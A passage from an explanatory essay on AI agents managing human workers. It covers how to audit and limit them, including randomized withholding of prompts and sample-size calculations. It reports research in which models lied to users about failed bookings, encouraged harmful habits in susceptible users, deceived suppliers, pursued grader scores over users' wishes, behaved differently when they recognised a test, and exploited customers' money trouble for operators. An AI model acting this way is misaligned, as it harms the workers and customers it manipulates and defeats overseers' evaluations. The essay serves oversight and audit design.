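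Andon Labs also differs from an ordinary operator. It told Leib that it runs the shop partly to find failures that people might want to keep out of future systems, and it publishes embarrassing ones. A company that wanted the shop to succeed would have replaced Luna by now, or at least restricted its purchasing. So far Luna has failed by being a forgetful and indulgent boss, which is nearly the opposite of what drivers and warehouse workers complain about.

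These are strong reasons not to equate Luna with Uber, but weaker reasons to expect AI managers in general to be harmless, because most of them concern the terms on which Andon Labs hired people, not the agent itself. The same kind of agent could direct couriers who are paid by the delivery. Its operator would then have Uber's reasons to want more of them on the road, and the agent could write to each one personally. Uber's local managers had to type Laura's texts themselves, and presumably had limited time to do so.

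The reply is also limited because it rests on what such an agent could do and what its operator would gain, and people have often been wrong about how well persuasion works. Uber never published evidence that its log-off prompt kept many drivers on the road. A more fluent version might work much better, or couriers might learn to ignore it as they do other work messages.

### No engineered engagement so far

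No published account shows an AI manager using engineered engagement. Neither Luna nor Mona appears to have set up games, scores or streaks for staff, or pressed them to stay past their shifts. Luna didn't mention being an AI so that people would apply, not to make them work longer or faster. The messages Rogers received about the flowers were meant to get him to do a job, but they were just nagging, and they failed.

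This is weak evidence that AI managers will not do it. The observations come from two small businesses and a few errands, mostly with models that newer ones have since surpassed, and Luna and Mona had little to gain from it given their employees' hours and pay. It would also be easy to miss. A reporter could find the pattern at Uber because the company sent different drivers the same kind of log-off prompt with different amounts. If an AI manager wrote privately to one employee about the course she was saving for, she would probably see the message as kind, perhaps correctly.

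## How to test and limit an AI manager

An AI manager could bring up an employee's course even if its operator never told it to. It might do so because it was trained on a result such as hours worked, or because it was simply told to keep the Saturday shifts filled.

### Learning from results

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores different responses from the model and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Suppose an AI manager is scored on how many extra hours its staff agree to work. If staff agree to more hours when messages mention their debts than when messages only list the open shifts, training will make messages about debts more likely, whether or not anyone at the company notices.

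Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this effect by training a small model to win the approval of simulated users. One version booked travel with a tool that returned an error users could not see. Users rated it lower when it admitted the problem, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Another version, acting as a therapist, learned to encourage habits such as drug use in users who wanted to hear that. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to identify them from their background details and gave the others appropriate advice.

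The remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to improve the AI therapist, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. After another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips. The model that targeted the 2% showed nothing unusual on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

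The researchers designed the users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment can't show how often such training goes wrong in practice. The experiment is also old for this field. But a manager trained on hours worked would deal with some workers who are short of money, and those workers could easily be in the same position as the 2% in the experiment.

Competition can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Problems such as false product claims and disinformation became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some increases were small. One model misrepresented products in 0.9% of its pitches before training and 1.4% afterward.

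A model may also learn to pursue the score itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's texts described the grader as preferring one style of code and users or OpenAI's leadership as preferring another. The other copy's texts reversed these preferences. The researchers made the preferences conflict because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as the user's too. Later versions followed the grader's preference more.

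The pattern also held for honesty. What the late version believed the grader rewarded strongly affected whether it kept a promise to a supervisor, much more than it did for the early version. An AI manager trained this way might treat workers fairly only while it expected to be scored on fairness. If so, passing a test would be weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

### Following a business goal

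An instruction can change a model's advice without any further training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models business goals that contradicted the advice they would otherwise have given. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

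Fourteen of the models pushed the operator's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. Across nine models with downloadable weights, the goal made models exploit customers' disclosures more often, and this increase was about 10 percentage points larger when money was tight than when it was "not an issue". An AI manager would often hear about money trouble. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so developers can apparently prevent this. The study did not include Claude, which runs Andon Market.

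These were single replies to invented customers. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such advice changes people's choices in a trial with 233 people, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. On hypothetical emotional dilemmas, people who talked to an adviser with a hidden goal switched to a harmful choice 42% of the time, compared with 13% for a neutral adviser. Yet almost as many people found the adviser with the hidden goal helpful (86%) as the neutral one (87%). A company that only asks workers whether their AI manager is helpful could miss a large effect on their decisions.

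Counting manipulative phrases is not a reliable way to measure how much an AI system influences people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30% of its replies contained cues such as appeals to fear or guilt when its instructions asked for them. When it had a hidden goal but was not asked for such cues and was told not to deceive, 9% did. The two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's views on policy. Google DeepMind (2026) now tracks harmful manipulation as a critical capability in its safety framework.

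A developer's general test may also be a poor guide to how a model will manage people. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how much they manipulated in five tasks, including bargaining, debate and sales. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order in every task and 0 means no relationship. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. Six models are too few to measure any one correlation well, but there was no sign of a general tendency to manipulate that a single test could capture.

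The recent test closest to running a shop is Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each model had a simulated year to make as much money as it could from a vending machine. All three deceived suppliers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A model might treat employees better than suppliers. Still, the models' only assigned goal was profit, which is also Luna's goal.

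### Withholding one kind of prompt

Suppose a delivery company wants to know how its AI manager's messages about earnings goals affect couriers who are about to log off. It could test them as follows:

1. The company logs every message and offer, what the AI manager knew about the courier at the time, and the instructions it was following.
2. The company and an outside auditor agree in advance on which messages count as earnings-goal prompts and which outcomes to compare.
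3. Each time the AI manager is about to send such a prompt, separate software decides at random whether to deliver it or show a plain log-off screen.
4. The auditor compares the two groups' hours, net hourly pay and injuries.
5. A week later, the auditor asks couriers in both groups whether they are glad they worked as long as they did.

The auditor needs the instructions because conversations may not reveal who is responsible. When Jiang and colleagues told assistants to hide their goals, software trained on open sales pushes could barely distinguish pushes ordered by the operator from those that came from the model's own habits. It scored between 53 and 61, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training it partly on examples with hidden goals raised its score on unfamiliar models to 84. The researchers suggest requiring operators to register their commercial goals so that auditors can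 look them up.

The auditor should calculate hourly pay after costs over all the time a courier is logged in, and calculate it separately for the extra time. If couriers without the prompt clear $160 in 8 hours, and those with it clear $162 in 8 hours and 15 minutes, average pay falls only from $20.00 an hour to $19.64, but pay for the extra 15 minutes is $2, or $8 an hour.

The question about regret also needs a comparison group, because some people regret long shifts that nobody encouraged. If 30% of couriers who got the prompt wish they had stopped earlier, compared with 20% of those who didn't get it, the prompt probably accounts for the 10-point difference.

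An increase in hours does not prove manipulation. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI manager improved human teams' performance through communication alone, perhaps just by coordinating them well. To check for manipulation, the company could explain the prompt to a third group and see whether it still increases hours.

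Withholding a prompt from workers is harder with an AI manager than with older software, because the AI can write a substitute. If it can't mention an earnings goal, it might appeal to loyalty instead, much as the booking assistant switched from lying to discouragement. Workers with and without the earnings prompt would then work equally long, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the prompt was harmless. A safer comparison group would get only fixed, neutral messages for the whole shift.

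Couriers also compete for the same orders. If prompts keep some of them on the road, the others wait longer and may go home early, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. The company can avoid most of this by turning the prompt on or off for a whole city on random nights, but the test then takes much longer because the company has to compare nights instead of individual shifts.

### How many shifts a test needs

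Shifts vary in length for many reasons, so a small effect is easy to miss. If shifts are independent, the approximate number needed is:

shifts per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ change)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If shift lengths have a standard deviation of two hours, detecting a 15-minute change takes 2 × 7.84 × (120 ÷ 15)², or about 1,000 shifts in each group.

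*Shifts needed when shift lengths have a standard deviation of two hours*

| Average change in shift length | Shifts per group |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 63 |
| 15 minutes | 1,000 |
| 3.75 minutes | 16,000 |
| 1.2 minutes | 157,000 |

The company should therefore count only shifts in which the AI manager was about to send the prompt. If that happens in one shift out of four and the analysis includes every shift, a 15-minute effect shrinks to an average of 3.75 minutes and the test needs 16 times as many shifts per group.

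Manipulation aimed at a few people is hard to detect, as the last row of the table shows. If a prompt adds an hour to the shifts of the 2% of workers in the worst financial trouble and doesn't change anyone else's, the average shift grows by only 1.2 minutes. An auditor who could study those workers separately would need just 63 shifts per group. But to find them, the auditor would need the kind of personal information the AI manager ideally should not use.

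The test also needs more shifts when each worker stays in one group for several shifts, because one person's shifts tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the number of shifts by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of shifts per worker and r is the correlation between them. With ten shifts per worker and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 shifts per group become 3,700, which takes 370 workers. Randomly assigning each shift to a group, instead of each worker, avoids most of this increase, but a prompt on Monday may still affect what the worker does on Tuesday.

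A large platform could collect data on 2,000 shifts in an evening, but Andon Market, with three people each working five shifts a week, would need more than two and a half years. The supplier of an AI manager could combine results from many small shops if the shops used the same version and similar instructions.

Detecting a change in injuries takes far more data because injuries are rare. Amazon's warehouses had 6.5 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023. At that rate, detecting a 20% increase would take about 6,600 full-time workers in each group for a year. Only the largest employers could run a test that large. Others could ask workers about pain or near misses, which are more common, though workers may not report them consistently.

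### Design limits and their costs

Companies can limit what an AI manager can do before they have test results. Some limits have been tried in ordinary software or in experiments, but there is little evidence on how they work with AI managers.

*Seven limits on an AI manager*

| Limit | Whether anyone has tried it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published pay formula | Yes, in Uber's old fares based on time and distance | Pay adjusts less to demand, and some workers exploit the rules |
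| No personal data in offers | Only indirectly, through fixed formulas | The operator pays bonuses to people who would have worked anyway |
| Neutral log-off screen | No published trial | Fewer hours, if the prompts worked |
| Enforced rest | Amazon ran a small test, but the software could not enforce its limit | Lost output and, for people paid by the job, lost income |
| Disclosure that the manager is an AI | Yes, in experiments | Some people may work less well |
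| A human who can reverse decisions | Yes, at Andon Market, and EU law requires it for some decisions | Staff time and slower decisions |
| Workers' access to their data | Yes, UK drivers used theirs for the Oxford audit | Work to make the data usable and protect customers' privacy |

A neutral log-off screen would show no earnings goal and give both buttons equal prominence. Uber has called its psychological features icing on the cake, so it can't easily object to the cost of this change. If the prompts hardly affect drivers' hours, Uber would lose little by removing them. A forecast of the next hour's earnings might be more useful to drivers than a blank screen, but the operator would have to keep it accurate.

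A total ban on personal data would also prevent an AI manager from doing useful things, such as not scheduling an employee on Saturdays because her child is at home. The company could instead use two systems. One would handle requests and could know about the child, while the other would write shift offers using only the list of open shifts, without seeing any conversations. This appears to be untested, and the first system might still leak some personal information to the second through the way it arranged the schedule.

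Enforced rest is the limit most likely to hurt the people it is meant to protect. A driver who needs $200 today and has earned $160 when the app shuts off is $40 short. The driver might open a rival app and keep working, so the limit would need to count hours across all apps. Guaranteed pay for standby time would reduce the need for such long days, but it would give the operator a reason to restrict how many people could log on.

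Disclosure is easy to provide. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, a screen reminded teams whether their manager was a person or an AI. Disclosure may make people respond less well, as Tong and colleagues found that employees were less productive when they learned that feedback came from an AI. For a similar reason, Luna left AI management out of its job listing. That is a poor excuse for secrecy, because a fact that would change people's choices is relevant to them.

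An AI manager that gives 100 workers 50 tasks each per day makes 5,000 daily assignments, too many for a human reviewer to check. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which describes how workers experience different kinds of workplace AI, found that they wanted to challenge individual assignments and also recurring patterns, such as the same people repeatedly getting the undesirable work. A reviewer could use monthly totals to check for these patterns without reading every assignment. Workers also had fewer conversations with human managers once an AI took over coordination, so they had fewer chances to negotiate exceptions. A reviewer who is available only for appeals would not replace those conversations.

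The easiest limit to add is a ban on manipulation in the AI manager's instructions. Zaman and colleagues found that all six models complied with such a ban in the sales task. But in another task, where a hidden directive discouraged models from passing on emails about a certain topic, a Llama model suppressed those emails despite the ban. El and Zou's results suggest that a ban may also weaken if the company later trains the model on sales or hours.

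### Complying in form while steering people

A capable system might obey all these limits and still steer workers. Suppose the log-off screen is neutral, the pay formula is public and offers contain no personal data. The system could still save well-paid trips for when most drivers go home. A driver would see only a lucky offer at the end of the night, with no message to complain about. A system rewarded for keeping drivers online could learn to do this from the results, without anyone programming it.

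The objection is also a problem for testing. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may act differently if it recognizes an evaluation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own analysis found awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema points out that this figure doesn't show how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time normally and 7% of the time when the prompt described the task as a benchmark.

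The objection is convincing against any safeguard that depends on reading messages or putting the AI manager through staged scenarios. It is weaker against random comparisons during ordinary work, because every shift is real and there is no artificial scenario to recognize. The auditor can also detect extra hours without knowing how the system produced them. A simple fixed rule would have to assign the comparison group's trips, since a neutral screen alone would not stop the system from holding back good trips for later. The company would also have to run the comparison all year, or the system might learn to behave differently during audits.

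*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) suggests using its method to study other tendencies that are hard to measure because models recognize tests. A developer could apply it to an AI manager by training one copy to believe that its grader rewards long hours while the operator wants rested staff, and another copy to believe the reverse. If the first copy pushed people to work much longer than the second, the developer would know that the system's restraint depended on what its grader rewarded. No one seems to have tried this.

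Some limits work regardless of how the AI manager behaves. If separate software closes a courier's account for the night after ten hours, no message can get that courier to work an eleventh hour on that app. Guaranteed pay works similarly, because it makes standby time expensive for the operator however persuasive the system is. These limits are crude, and they would also stop some people from working hours they want.

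Random comparisons can also miss changes that affect the whole workforce. If an AI manager gradually persuades everyone that ten-hour days are normal, the comparison group will work them too. Surveys about regret might reveal this, but only if the operator keeps the answers out of the AI manager's score. Otherwise training would favor whatever made workers say they were satisfied, as it did with the simulated users who could not see that their bookings had failed.
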